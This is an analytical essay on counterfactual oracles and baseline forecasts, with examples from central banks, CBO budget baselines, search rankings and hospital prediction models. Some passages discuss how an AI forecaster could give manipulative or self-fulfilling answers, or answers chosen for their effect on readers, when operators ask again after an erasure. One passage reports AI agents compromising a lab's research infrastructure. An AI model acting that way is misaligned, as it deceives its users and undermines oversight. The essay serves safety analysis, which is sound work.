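A default policy that works well causes a different problem. Suppose each step of tightening by a central bank takes one point off inflation, so that $k=-1$, and suppose that by default the bank tightens until inflation is back at its target of 2 per cent. Then $a_0 = B-2$, and

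$$F = B - (B-2) = 2.$$

If a central bank's default policy holds inflation at 2 per cent whatever happens to demand, the oracle forecasts 2 per cent in both a boom and a slump. These forecasts are correct, but the bank learns nothing about demand from them. No real bank controls inflation this closely, but the more fully a default policy offsets changes in underlying conditions, the less a baseline forecast reveals about them.

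### A lab asks when its own research will succeed

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), such a system could set its own research questions, whereas the "automated research intern" that OpenAI says it already has carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. Suppose OpenAI asked a counterfactual oracle when it will have the automated researcher.

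The date depends heavily on OpenAI. OpenAI says that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems, and in the summer of 2026 they did pause. On July 20, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it uses for training. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On August 7, it imposed further restrictions because of early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. The computing power allocated to models of that class fell by another 59.2 per cent in the following week.

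Arrival dates are given in months from September 2026, so March 2028 is month 18. Let $B$ be the number of months the research would take without interruption and $a$ the number of months for which the lab pauses, and assume that each month of pause delays the research by a month. Suppose the oracle answers 22 months, which is July 2028. The research may be harder than OpenAI thought ($B = 22$, $a = 0$), or it may take 18 months of work and the forecast includes a four-month pause ($B = 18$, $a = 4$). The date alone doesn't favour either explanation. If the first is right, OpenAI has more time to prepare safeguards. If the second is right, something will probably go wrong badly enough to stop the lab for four months, and the safeguards are more urgent than OpenAI thought.

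A month of pause also may not delay progress by a full month. When the restrictions of August 7 cut the computing power for Astra-class models, the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall. OpenAI's researchers seem to have moved much of their work to those other models. If that work also brings the automated researcher closer, $k$ is well below one.

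An answer of exactly March 2028 would be easier to misuse. The oracle would have based that date on a world in which OpenAI keeps trying to meet its target, but managers might conclude that the technology will arrive then whatever they do, and that slowing down would achieve nothing. They can learn from the forecast that their plan is on course, but they can't use it as an argument for keeping to the plan.

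### Forecasts that presuppose precautions

A lab might face a 20 per cent annual risk of a serious accident without safeguards and a 2 per cent risk with them. If the safeguards are in place and the lab would keep them by default, the oracle forecasts a 2 per cent risk.

An accident would cost £1 billion, and the safeguards cost £50 million a year. The managers reason that even perfect safeguards could save only 2 per cent of £1 billion, or £20 million a year. They drop the safeguards, and the risk rises to 20 per cent. The safeguards had been saving £180 million a year, so the lab is now £130 million a year worse off on average. As in sending the asthma patients home, the mistake was to read the forecast of 2 per cent as the risk without safeguards, when it already included the 18 points that the safeguards take off.

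Scoring the oracle does not expose the error. After an erasure, nobody has read the forecast, so the lab keeps its safeguards, has accidents in 2 per cent of years, and gives the oracle an excellent score.

If the lab asks every year and its default is to do what it did the year before, it can repeat the mistake indefinitely. In the first year the forecast is 2 per cent, so the lab drops the safeguards and the risk rises to 20 per cent. In the second year the default is to go without them, so the forecast is 20 per cent, the lab brings them back and the risk falls to 2 per cent. In the third year it drops them again. Every year, the forecast is wrong about the risk the lab actually faces. Over ten years, the chance of at least one accident is about 70 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for a lab that keeps its safeguards throughout.

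OpenAI, for example, might ask an oracle how often agents will compromise its research infrastructure in the year after it introduced new restrictions over the summer. The forecast would be based on those restrictions staying in force, so a low number would not be a reason to lift them.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a forecaster called a Scientist AI, which has no goals of its own, and includes a partial remedy. Before people see an answer, a second copy of the forecaster assesses whether showing it might cause harm, without changing the answer itself. In the example, the second copy would have to predict that the managers will misread the 2 per cent, which is more a prediction about the managers than about accidents. It would be simpler to print the assumption next to the number, as in "2 per cent, if the present safeguards stay in place".

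### Asking again after an erasure

Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule against asking a second oracle after an erasure is harder to obey when more depends on the answer. Suppose a regulator expects to gain £100 million from a forecast of which banks are about to fail, and one answer in a hundred is erased. The rule costs the regulator £1 million on average before it asks, but the full £100 million after an erasure, when it could still ask a second oracle. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein write in an Alignment Forum post that operators would probably give in and ask the same question repeatedly, perhaps in different words, because they would want answers to all their questions.

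If the first oracle foresees this, its answer changes. Call the two erasures $E_1$ and $E_2$. The user wants $\mathbb{E}(F\mid E_1,E_2)$, the outcome when it reads neither answer, but the first oracle gets its best score by reporting $\mathbb{E}(F\mid E_1)$. With an erasure probability of $\varepsilon$, that is

$$o_1 = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}(F\mid E_1,\text{ user reads } o_2) + \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}(F\mid E_1,E_2).$$

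The finance ministry in the earlier example builds public works only when the forecast is above 7.25 per cent. Suppose unemployment will be 8 per cent without the works and 6 per cent with them. If the ministry would not ask again after an answer was erased, the oracle forecasts 8 per cent, the ministry builds the works, and unemployment is 6 per cent.

Now suppose the ministry asks a second oracle whenever the first oracle's answer is erased. The second oracle forecasts 8 per cent unemployment, and 99 times in 100 the ministry reads this and builds public works. The first oracle predicts this and answers $0.99\times 6 + 0.01\times 8 = 6.02$. Usually there is no erasure, so the ministry reads 6.02, sees no need for public works and ends up with 8 per cent unemployment. The forecast is again too low because it assumes public works that the ministry decides against after reading it.

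With a third oracle, the first answer would be 7.98 and the ministry would build after all. So whether it builds depends on whether it is prepared to ask an odd or an even number of times. With an endless supply of identical oracles there would be no right answer, because any forecast above 7.25 leads to 6 per cent and any other leads to 8.

Asking again is not always harmful. If a student will pass an exam unless told that they will fail, both oracles forecast a pass, and the student passes. The danger is greatest when the second oracle is a copy of the first, or the same model answering a rephrased question. Suppose the model's policy is to forecast that a certain bank will fail. An erasure hides the first answer, so the regulator asks again. The second answer leaks, depositors panic and the bank fails. The first answer then gets a high score. Hudson and Treutlein describe this as contamination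 of the training signal, because training on the erased episodes ends up rewarding self-fulfilling answers.

One could instead train the oracle to assume that an erasure also hides every repeat of the question, but it would have almost no such episodes to learn from. If one answer in a hundred is erased, three erasures in a row happen once in a million times. A ministry that got three blank answers in a row would also probably think the oracle was broken and act as if it were.

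Users of the variant in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* never lose an answer, so they are never tempted to consult a second oracle. But the machine still has to predict what they would do if the screen were blank, so a habit of consulting one would still make its answers harder to interpret. It also has no examples of blank screens to learn from. The paper suggests using past occasions when people received an answer to another question that told them nothing about this one. Those occasions may be a poor guide to how a government would behave if it lost a forecast of a banking crisis.

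### Forecasting a world without oracles

Since the trouble comes from users who look for another answer, the oracle might instead describe a world in which it doesn't exist. Hudson and Treutlein object that people in such a world would have every reason to build an oracle and ask it. To prevent this, the question would have to assume that nobody can build oracles.

A world where oracles are impossible is very different from ours, and how much this matters depends on the question. Hudson and Treutlein think such a world might still produce useful research on making AI safe, but not good policies for delaying the deployment of very advanced AI. A government considering a delay needs to know how labs would respond and what their systems could do in the meantime. A forecast that excludes a large class of capable AI systems leaves out much of what the government wants to delay. The boundary of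 that class is also unclear, since many existing programs make predictions and some have moved markets. Developers would also have no episodes on which to train or score such forecasts, because they can erase an answer at random but cannot make oracles impossible at random.

They also suggest replacing the missing answer with one from a much simpler oracle that gives a fixed set of probabilities. The forecast then describes a world in which the user has read those probabilities. This seems more practical for a ministry, which could agree to use, say, the average of the latest published forecasts after an erasure. That gives it something to work with and makes it less tempted to ask again. The main oracle must not control which replacement is used, or it could use that choice to influence the world it is forecasting.

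### The two baselines of the US Congressional Budget Office

Some governments already write their defaults down. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates what a bill would cost by comparing the budget under the bill with a baseline, which is the projected budget without it. The law sets the baseline's assumptions. CBO (2026) projects the next ten years assuming that tax and spending laws generally stay as they are. It defines current trade policy as the policy in place on November 20, 2025, and, for the budget projections, current law as the law in place on January 14, 2026.

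Even assuming that "laws stay as they are" requires detailed rules. *The February 2026 CBO Baseline* (Towner, 2026) lists several: most temporary tax cuts expire on schedule, but some temporary programmes, such as food aid, continue past their expiry dates, and spending that Congress sets each year grows with inflation.

In 2025 the choice of default decided whether the largest tax bill of the year seemed to raise the deficit or lower it. Many tax cuts from 2017 were about to expire, and the bill extended them. The Senate's version would add nearly $3.3 trillion to deficits over a decade when measured against the usual current-law baseline, in which the cuts expire (Bloomberg, 2025: *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says*). At the Republicans' request, CBO also compared the bill with a "current-policy" baseline, which the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee had adjusted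 to assume that 26 provisions of the 2017 act would be extended (CBO, 2025). The same bill would cut deficits by $507.6 billion against that baseline.

CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025) shows the same split for the tax part of the bill. The Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* shows it in the final estimates for the signed law.

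| Effect on deficits over ten years | Against current law | Against current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole Senate bill | +$3.3 trillion | −$0.51 trillion |
| Its tax title alone | +$3.5 trillion | −$0.3 trillion |
| Law as signed | +$3.4 trillion | −$0.37 trillion |

The two columns differ by about $3.8 trillion in every row, roughly the cost of extending the 2017 provisions, which the second baseline had already counted. Both estimates are correct for their own baselines, but anyone who hears only one and doesn't know its default can be wrong by trillions. The chairman who adjusted the baseline also belonged to the party that wanted the bill to look cheap. A lab manager who wants to release a model early has the same motive to write a default under which early release seems to add no risk. Someone with no stake in the decision should write the default before anyone sees the forecast.

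CBO builds its baseline on current law, but a counterfactual oracle can't, because its score depends on what actually happens after an erasure. The chapter *Current Services Estimates* in the US budget for 2027 describes a baseline as a benchmark for measuring changes in policy, not a prediction of how the budget process will end. In June 2025, the current-law baseline had the tax cuts expiring even though Congress was working on a bill to extend them. An oracle's baseline forecast would have included most of the cost of extending them, because Congress was likely to pass the bill.

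A user could put the default into the question instead. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* allows for questions that assume someone takes "a predefined mitigating action". But the probability of an outcome given an assumption is the probability of both divided by the probability of the assumption. If the assumption is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, and training cannot favour any answer over another. The AI could then choose an answer for its effect on the reader. The paper therefore recommends rejecting questions whose assumptions are too improbable. A lab would be making such an assumption if its question said that it would halt indefinitely after every erasure, when everyone knows that it would carry on.

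### What a default statement has to specify

Suppose a frontier lab wants to know how many serious cyberattacks criminals will carry out with its next model by the end of August. Its statement might look like this:

| | Too vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | "We will release the model responsibly" | Release on March 1 with the safeguards now in place, unless testers find a critical capability |
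| Timing | "For the time being" | From today until the count is in on August 31 |
| Other advisers | "We will consult experts" | The usual monthly security report; no second oracle and no extra panel |
| Who is bound | "The company" | The chief executive, the board and the release team |

The lab learns more from specifying a fixed action than a flexible one, because a default that adapts to every threat hides the threats, as the central bank's did. But after an erasure the lab has to carry out what it wrote down, and it should not release a dangerous model just to keep the forecast easy to interpret. The exception for a critical capability is a compromise that makes the forecast a little harder to interpret, so the lab should also ask the oracle for the probability that the exception will apply.

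The dates have to cover the whole period until the outcome is known, including any later forecasts of it. If the lab's January answer is erased and the lab asks in April about the same August total, that counts as asking again, even if both questions were scheduled from the start. The January answer will then describe a world in which the lab reads the April one. An erasure should therefore hide every forecast of that total until August 31.

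The lab's statement can include advisers it would consult anyway, since their advice is part of the default. It has to exclude any the lab would call in only because the oracle's answer was missing. Otherwise the forecast describes a lab alarmed by the erasure itself. The lab also can't switch off any oracles that rival labs may have.

The lab's board can bind its own staff but not a regulator that orders a recall, just as a finance minister can bind the ministry but not parliament or the next government. The oracle has to predict what these others would do. It also has to predict whether the people who signed the statement will keep to it, which they will seldom have had to do, because an institution that asks four questions a year and loses one answer in a hundred goes through an erasure once in 25 years on average.

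## Measuring how much the user changes what is forecast

A ministry that has written down its default policy knows which world the oracle's forecast describes, but it still has to find out how far its other options would move the outcome from that forecast. It can estimate this before consulting the oracle by studying the effects of its own actions. Later, it can compare outcomes when it reads the oracle's answer with outcomes when the answer is erased.

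### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how much a company can change people's behaviour through its algorithms. Take a population of $N$ people. Let $z_i$ be the data about person $i$ as things stand, and $z_i(a)$ what they would be if the company took action $a$. The average change that the action causes is

$$D(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\big[d\big(z_i, z_i(a)\big)\big],$$

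where $d$ measures how far apart two sets of data are. The company's performative power $P$ is the largest value of $D(a)$ that any of its available actions can produce. Suppose $z_i$ is 1 for someone who is unemployed and 0 for everyone else. If a public works programme gives jobs to two people in every hundred and changes nothing else, the ministry's power is at least 0.02. The investigator needs no model of the economy and doesn't have to find the most powerful action, because the effect of any one action already sets a lower bound.

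Hardt and colleagues also prove that a company with little power loses little by ignoring it. If the company trains a predictive model as though the model could not change the data, its expected loss is at most $4LP$ above the lowest it could achieve, where $P$ is the company's power and $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data. The bound $2L\delta$ for a user that takes a baseline forecast at face value rests on the same reasoning. But testing one action gives only a lower bound on the user's influence. The test can show that a ministry's influence is large, but not that it is small, because the ministry may have stronger actions that nobody tested.

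$P$ also counts changes that cancel out. If the public works cause two people in every hundred to gain jobs and one other to lose theirs, $P$ is at least 0.03, although the unemployment rate falls by only one point. The ministry needs the net effect to correct a forecast of the national rate.

### An experiment on search engines

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. The case depended on how much traffic a search engine can redirect by moving a result. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this without access to Google's algorithm. Their browser extension rearranged the results page before the user saw it, choosing the arrangement at random for each search. Between September 2023 and January 2024 they collected 56,971 clicks from 85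 volunteers, and kept 45,625 after cleaning the data. Nearly 99 per cent of the clicks were on Google.

| Change on Google | Effect on clicks for the result that moved down |
|---|---|
| First result moves to second place | From 43% of clicks to 24%, a loss of 44% |
| First result moves to third place | A fall of 27 percentage points, a loss of more than half |
| Second result moves to third place | A loss of 39% |

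The first result's loss of clicks reached 66 per cent when it was demoted and the page also showed advertisements and shopping boxes, but only 3.2 per cent of clicks came from searches with such boxes.

In every arrangement, the top result got the most clicks on average. If we treat a ranking as a forecast of which result people will click most, every forecast came true, including those the researchers made by swapping results at random. Google's ranking did contain some information, since its first choice got more clicks when placed at the top than the other results did when placed there. But we could not have learned this just from seeing that people clicked most on the top result.

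A lab or a ministry can copy the method for some of its decisions. For example, a lab can vary a warning message across user accounts, and an employment ministry can vary offers of training across job-seekers. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note in *Performative Prediction* (2023) that the measure works for any outcome of interest, not only prices. In their theoretical model, a firm's power falls when competitors offer the same service, so a lab should remeasure its power after a rival releases a comparable model.

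The method fails for decisions that apply to everyone at once. The search experiment relied on tens of thousands of separate searches, but a finance ministry has only one economy. The experiment also assumed that the arrangement of one search's results did not affect what people did in the next search. A lab may not be able to assume the same about its accounts. If it blocks suspicious requests on half of them, criminals may move to the other half, and comparing the halves would then not show what blocking such requests everywhere would do. The researchers also kept their changes too small for users to notice, which a government cannot do with a tax rate. They did this because an earlier experiment on Bing, part of the Commission's investigation, had ended after a week when the rearrangements made the results too poor for users. Even for search engines, other users might respond somewhat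 differently from the volunteers, whom the researchers had approached personally.

### Comparing accuracy in erased and read episodes

Regular use of a counterfactual oracle is a randomized experiment, because a random draw decides whether anyone reads each answer. The user can score both the answers it reads and the erased ones, but reward the oracle only for the erased ones. If accuracy differs between the two groups by more than chance explains, reading the answers must have changed the outcomes. In the experiment with 26 fictional companies, for example, the error fell to zero only in the erased episodes.

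The gap doesn't show how reading the forecast changed the outcomes, since the user may have acted differently or other people may have reacted to it. It also doesn't show whether the change was for the better, because a ministry that acts to prevent unemployment hopes to make its forecasts wrong. The ministry should also not choose between oracles by their accuracy in read episodes, because that would favour oracles whose forecasts are self-fulfilling.

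The gap can be small even when the effects are large. Suppose a regulator asks about 100 banks, and the oracle forecasts that 50 will fail and 50 will survive.

| | Nobody reads the forecasts | The regulator reads them |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast to fail, and fail | 40 | 50 |
| Forecast to fail, but survive | 10 | 0 |
| Forecast to survive, and survive | 40 | 30 |
| Forecast to survive, but fail | 10 | 20 |
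| Correct forecasts | 80 | 80 |
| Failures | 50 | 70 |

When the regulator reads the forecasts, it sends its inspectors to the 50 banks on the danger list. Their arrival frightens depositors, and ten banks fail that would otherwise have survived. Meanwhile, ten banks that the inspectors have stopped visiting take too many risks and fail. Ten wrong forecasts have become right and ten right ones wrong, so accuracy stays at 80 per cent even though 20 more banks fail. An auditor who checked the two kinds of forecast separately would notice a change, because all the forecasts of failure are now right, but only 60 per cent of the forecasts of survival are. The auditor would still have to count the failures to learn that the change was harmful.

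*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) describes a more drastic test for systems that make many automatic predictions. The operator temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a fixed checkerboard pattern and checks whether the data start to follow it. If cases of a certain kind multiply wherever the pattern predicts them, the predictions are self-fulfilling. A video site could try this with little harm, but a regulator can't announce arbitrary bank failures to test whether its predictions cause them.

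### How many erasures the comparison needs

Suppose an oracle is right 80 per cent of the time when its answer is erased, and thousands of read episodes have already fixed its accuracy there at 70 per cent. The auditor accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap. The usual approximation for the number of erased cases is

$$n \approx \frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{0.7\times 0.3}+0.84\sqrt{0.8\times 0.2}\big)^2}{(0.8-0.7)^2} \approx 153.$$

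The square roots measure how much a single right-or-wrong result varies by chance, first without a gap and then with one. The factors 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the two error rates the auditor accepts. If one answer in a hundred is erased, collecting 153 erased cases takes about 15,300 consultations. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap makes the test nearly four times as long.

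| Accuracy when erased | Accuracy when read | Erased cases needed | Consultations at 1% erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 43 | 4,300 |
| 80% | 70% | 153 | 15,300 |
| 80% | 75% | 563 | 56,300 |

A lab that asks 50 routine questions a day would reach 15,300 questions in about ten months. A ministry that asks four a year would need more than 3,800 years. The ministry could shorten the test by erasing half the answers, which it then couldn't use. It would need about 588 consultations, 294 with the answer erased and 294 with it shown, but these would still take 147 years.

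These figures also hold only if the cases are independent. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design lets a user ask many questions in one episode, but a hundred forecasts about the same recession are likely to be right or wrong together. An institution decides whether to rescue a banking system or halt a model's development only a handful of times, under different conditions each time, so no accuracy comparison will be ready in time to guide the decision.

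### Accurate forecasts that harm patients

Hospitals have a similar problem with models trained on past patients' records, whose predictions are in effect baseline forecasts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a model can look as good as before, or even better, after doctors start to use it, even though patients do worse.

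Their example is a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients it was helping.

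Suppose 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones, and that radiotherapy raises survival from 20 to 40 per cent in the first group and does not change it in the second.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUC of the model | 0.65 | 0.75 |

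The AUC is a standard measure of how well a model tells two groups apart. Here it is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It rises because 20 more patients die under the new policy, and their deaths widen the difference between the two groups.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their result for a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. If doctors then treat only patients with a good forecast, and the treatment never lowers the chance of survival, the AUC cannot fall. The policy harms a group if it takes away a treatment that was helping or adds one that is harmful. Both results hold however accurate the model was on the old records. In simulations, harmful models kept or improved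 their AUC even without extreme treatment effects, and the increase sometimes exceeded 0.1.

A rise in the AUC can also accompany better survival. If the hospital had previously treated nobody, and the therapy helped the patients with slow-growing tumours, the same policy would have raised both. The AUC can also fall because a forecast helped patients. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two uses of forecasts in hospitals. A forecast that a patient will soon be readmitted can prompt extra care that prevents it, while a forecast of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. A hospital that judged both models by their accuracy might keep the harmful one and drop the other.

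Such harm can also last. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a hospital that uses a model to deny ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 per cent. If this excludes people who have had stem-cell transplants, their survival may get worse. Later improvements in ECMO could improve their chances, but the hospital wouldn't notice because it no longer tries the treatment on them.

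Calibration is a stricter test than the AUC. If a model is calibrated, 40 per cent of the patients it gives a 40 per cent chance of survival will survive. In the radiotherapy example, only 20 per cent of those patients survive under the new policy, so a calibration check would reveal the change. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can stay calibrated after deployment only if the new policy changes no one's treatment, or changes it only where treatment has no effect. They conclude that a model that stays calibrated is useless for treatment decisions. Their conclusion doesn't apply to umbrella decisions. A lab that uses a forecast of cyberattacks only to decide how many staff to hire can benefit from the forecast even if it stays perfectly calibrated.

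### Withholding answers at random

The audit therefore has to compare the results that the user cares about, such as deaths, bank failures or profits, with and without the answer. The best test of a medical model, according to van Amsterdam and colleagues, is a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to it and others not, and then compares how their patients fare. A user of a counterfactual oracle already withholds answers at random. It only has to record its own payoff as well as the oracle's score. If $\bar U_{\text{read}}$ and $\bar U_{\text{erased}}$ are its average payoffs in the two kinds of episode, then

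$$\hat V = \bar U_{\text{read}} - \bar U_{\text{erased}}$$

estimates the decision value of the answers, provided that the user keeps to its default after an erasure and doesn't ask again.

For the large seller in the earlier example, the audit would detect a large loss quickly but a small gain very slowly. By default, the seller earns £42,000 or £66,000, depending on demand. If it uses the forecasts without correcting for its own effect, it either earns £10,000 or loses £14,000, so a single erasure would reveal the mistake. If it does correct for its effect, it gains only about £670, which is small compared with the ordinary swings in its profit. Detecting that gain would take about 2,500 erasures, or 250,000 consultations at a 1 per cent erasure rate.

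Comparing read and erased episodes that had the same forecast would shorten this enormously, which is possible because the oracle gives its answer before the random draw. With a forecast of 14, the seller earns 66 after an erasure and 66.67 after reading; with a forecast of 10, it earns 42 and 42.67. The difference is 0.67 in both cases, so in this simple market the noise disappears completely. Real payoffs would still vary for other reasons, but less than before. The automatic scorer would have to make the comparison and report only the averages, because nobody may read the erased answers.

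Withholding single forecasts works badly if readers apply what they learn from one case to the next. A caseworker who has read forecasts for 50 job-seekers may guess the forecast for the 51st, which shrinks the difference between cases where the forecast was read and cases where it was erased. Withholding forecasts from whole offices, hospitals or teams of bank inspectors then works better. A government can do this for services it runs in many places, but not for its budget or its interest rate.

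### What past records can reveal

Many institutions have years of recorded forecasts and outcomes but never withheld forecasts at random. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows that such records can't, in general, separate a prediction's effect on the outcome from its accuracy. Suppose a bank's model always gives the same score to applicants with the same finances, and those with weak finances often default. The records can't show whether the defaults were caused by weak finances or by the high interest rates that followed from the scores.

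The authors identify three situations in which the records are enough:

- The predictions contain some randomness, so that similar people received different ones.
- The model's predictions follow a more complicated pattern than the real influence of people's characteristics on the outcome, and the prediction adds its own effect in proportion to its size.
- The predictions fall into a few classes, while everything else affects the outcome smoothly, and the prediction's effect is again separable. Applicants just above and just below the line between "safe" and "risky" are then nearly alike except for the label, so a jump in defaults at the line is the effect of the label.

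The experiments used census data with artificial effects of prediction added. In all three situations, an ordinary learning method that took the old predictions as an input could forecast outcomes under a new model about as well as if it had trained on data from that model. Even a little randomness in the predictions was enough for this to work. Outside these situations, including the old predictions made the forecasts worse than leaving them out.

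The method requires that the institution recorded every prediction, that one person's prediction doesn't affect another person's outcome, and that the records contain whatever the predictions were based on. The last condition is hard to meet with a very capable oracle, which may base its forecast on signs of trouble at a bank that aren't in the regulator's files. If the bank then fails, the regulator can't tell from the records whether the forecast caused the failure or the bank would have failed anyway.

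*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that large data sets may let researchers identify decisions that doctors made without an AI prediction, or patients they treated even though the AI predicted a poor outcome. Such cases resemble erasures, but they are not random. A doctor who keeps treating a patient after a hopeless forecast may have noticed something the model missed, and the patient's recovery would then make the treatment look more effective than it is.

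## Correcting a baseline forecast for the user's own actions

An institution can keep using baseline forecasts, however powerful it is, if it has estimated its own effect on the outcome. It takes the forecast of what will happen under its default policy and adds the estimated effect of doing something else. Central banks have worked in roughly this way for decades, using forecasts from staff economists and their models instead of an oracle.

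Take again an outcome $F = B + k\,a$, made up of a background $B$ and an effect of $k$ per unit of action. The forecast $o$ describes the default action $a_0$, so the expected outcome of any other action $a$ is $o + k(a - a_0)$. To bring this to a target $T$, the user sets

$$a = a_0 - \frac{o - T}{k}.$$

Suppose the oracle forecasts inflation of 4 per cent under a central bank's default path for interest rates. The target is 2 per cent, and each percentage point added to the interest rate lowers inflation by half a point, so $k = -0.5$. To lower inflation by 2 points, the bank should add $2/0.5 = 4$ points to its default rate, so a default of 4 per cent becomes 8 per cent. The bank doesn't need to know what inflation would be with no policy at all, because $B$ cancels out.

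The bank needs to know $a_0$, because a mistake about its default would make the correction wrong, as it did for the large seller. As a simple precaution, it can ask the oracle two questions in the same episode, one about inflation and one about the bank's own interest rate. After an erasure, the automatic scorer can look up both. If $k$ is constant, the rule requires only the two averages.

The rule assumes that the effect is separable and proportional to the size of the change, and that the user knows $k$ for the date it cares about. It also assumes that reading the forecast affects only the user's action, and that the user cares only about the target. A central bank would also consider unemployment before raising its rate from 4 to 8 per cent.

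### What central banks assume about themselves

To forecast inflation, a central bank must assume a path for its own interest rate. Goodhart (2009), in *The Interest Rate Conditioning Assumption*, compares the three main choices. Each puts a different path in place of $a_0$.

| Assumed path | Where it comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | The latest interest rate | The bank may have no intention of keeping it |
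| Market | The rates implied by market prices | Traders may misjudge the bank, and prices include a reward for risk |
| Own | The bank's plan | The committee has to agree on one, and the public may take it for a promise |

Most banks began with the constant rate. The Bank of England used it from its first Inflation Report, at the end of 1992, until May 2004, according to an earlier version of Goodhart's paper, *The Interest rate conditioning assumption*. A constant rate is an odd assumption when a bank is planning a series of increases, because the forecast includes inflation that the bank intends to prevent. Many banks were planning such increases in 2004–06, and there was a shift to the market path. New Zealand had already adopted its own planned path, and Norway and Sweden later did the same.

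A forecast based on the bank's own planned path comes closest to a baseline forecast. But a counterfactual oracle would forecast what the bank would do if the answer were erased, including any departures from that plan.

The Bank of England still uses the market path. In 2023, after inflation rose far above its forecasts, it asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, found that the Bank's recent record was about average among seven central banks, all of which had done badly. Coroneo (2026), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, likewise found the Bank's inflation forecasts accurate by common benchmarks despite the large errors. The most serious problems Bernanke identified were old software and neglected models. The Bank's main economic model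 had so many shortcomings that staff no longer used it to predict the effects of interest rate changes, and instead estimated $k$ with other models and their own judgement.

The review also explains how the Bank used to signal the direction of a correction without giving its size. If the forecast put inflation above 2 per cent two or three years ahead, traders could infer that the Bank thought the market path was too low. This signal has become harder to read in the past decade because, after large shocks, the Bank has more often published forecasts in which inflation returns to target only slowly.

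Bernanke lists several faults in the market path itself. If the Bank's decision surprises traders, the path moves, and the published forecast is out of date at once, as Goodhart had pointed out. The Bank also averages market prices over a period that normally ends a week before the meeting. And some forecasts have rested on assumptions that hardly anyone believed:

- In February 2021 the Bank forecast high unemployment because it had to assume that the government's furlough scheme would end, although most people expected an extension.
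- In August 2022 it forecast high inflation and a long recession on the assumption that the government would do nothing about household energy bills.
- In November 2022 it forecast another long recession, largely because the market path was probably higher than the Bank's own committee expected.

The first two cases concern the government's default policy, not the Bank's. The Bank followed official announcements, partly to avoid appearing to make the government's decisions for it. A counterfactual oracle's forecast would have accounted for the government's likely decisions, so the Bank could have limited its correction to its own actions.

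More broadly, Bernanke objects that one forecast can't show which policy is best, because that requires comparing the effects of different policies. The review recommends that the Bank give less prominence to its central forecast and regularly prepare alternative scenarios, some with different interest rates. It defers the question of whether the Bank should publish its own planned path for interest rates.

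### What the Bank of England has changed

The Bank of England accepted all twelve recommendations, and *Managing the present, shaping the future* (Lombardelli, 2024) describes the Bank's plan for implementing them. The Bank's April 2026 *Monetary Policy Report*, published while a war in the Middle East was driving up energy prices, gave three scenarios and no central forecast. The July report included a central projection again, along with scenarios and a section of policy simulations.

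The Bank of England's November report keeps this arrangement. One of its scenarios has higher energy prices and a stronger response from wages and other prices, and the other has weaker demand. Both scenarios and the main projection use the same market path for the Bank's interest rate, which rises from 4 per cent to 4.9 per cent by the end of 2027.

| Forecast of inflation (per cent) | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |
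|---|---|---|---|
| Central projection | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Higher energy prices | 5.5 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Weaker demand | 3.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Inflation misses the target in the two scenarios partly because the Bank does not react in them. The correction rule, applied to the end of 2028 with the illustrative effect of half a point, would add 2 points to the market path if energy prices rise further and subtract 1.6 points if demand weakens. The Bank makes a more careful calculation of the same kind, using simulations that its committee treats as advice. One simulation calculates the interest rates that best balance deviations of inflation from the target, lost or excess output, and abrupt rate changes. For the central projection, the simulated rates stay close to the market path at first and then fall somewhat below it. They are higher if energy prices rise further and eventually lower if demand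 weakens.

So the Bank now publishes a forecast on a fixed interest-rate path and an estimate of how far to depart from it, but it still takes that path from market prices. Alan Taylor, a member of the Bank's rate-setting committee, thinks this is a mistake. In *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026) calls the old practice of inferring the right interest rate from a forecast on the market path "a convoluted fixed-point problem". Market prices have predicted interest rates very poorly over the past 20 years, and Taylor would prefer a path from the Bank's own models, as in Sweden.

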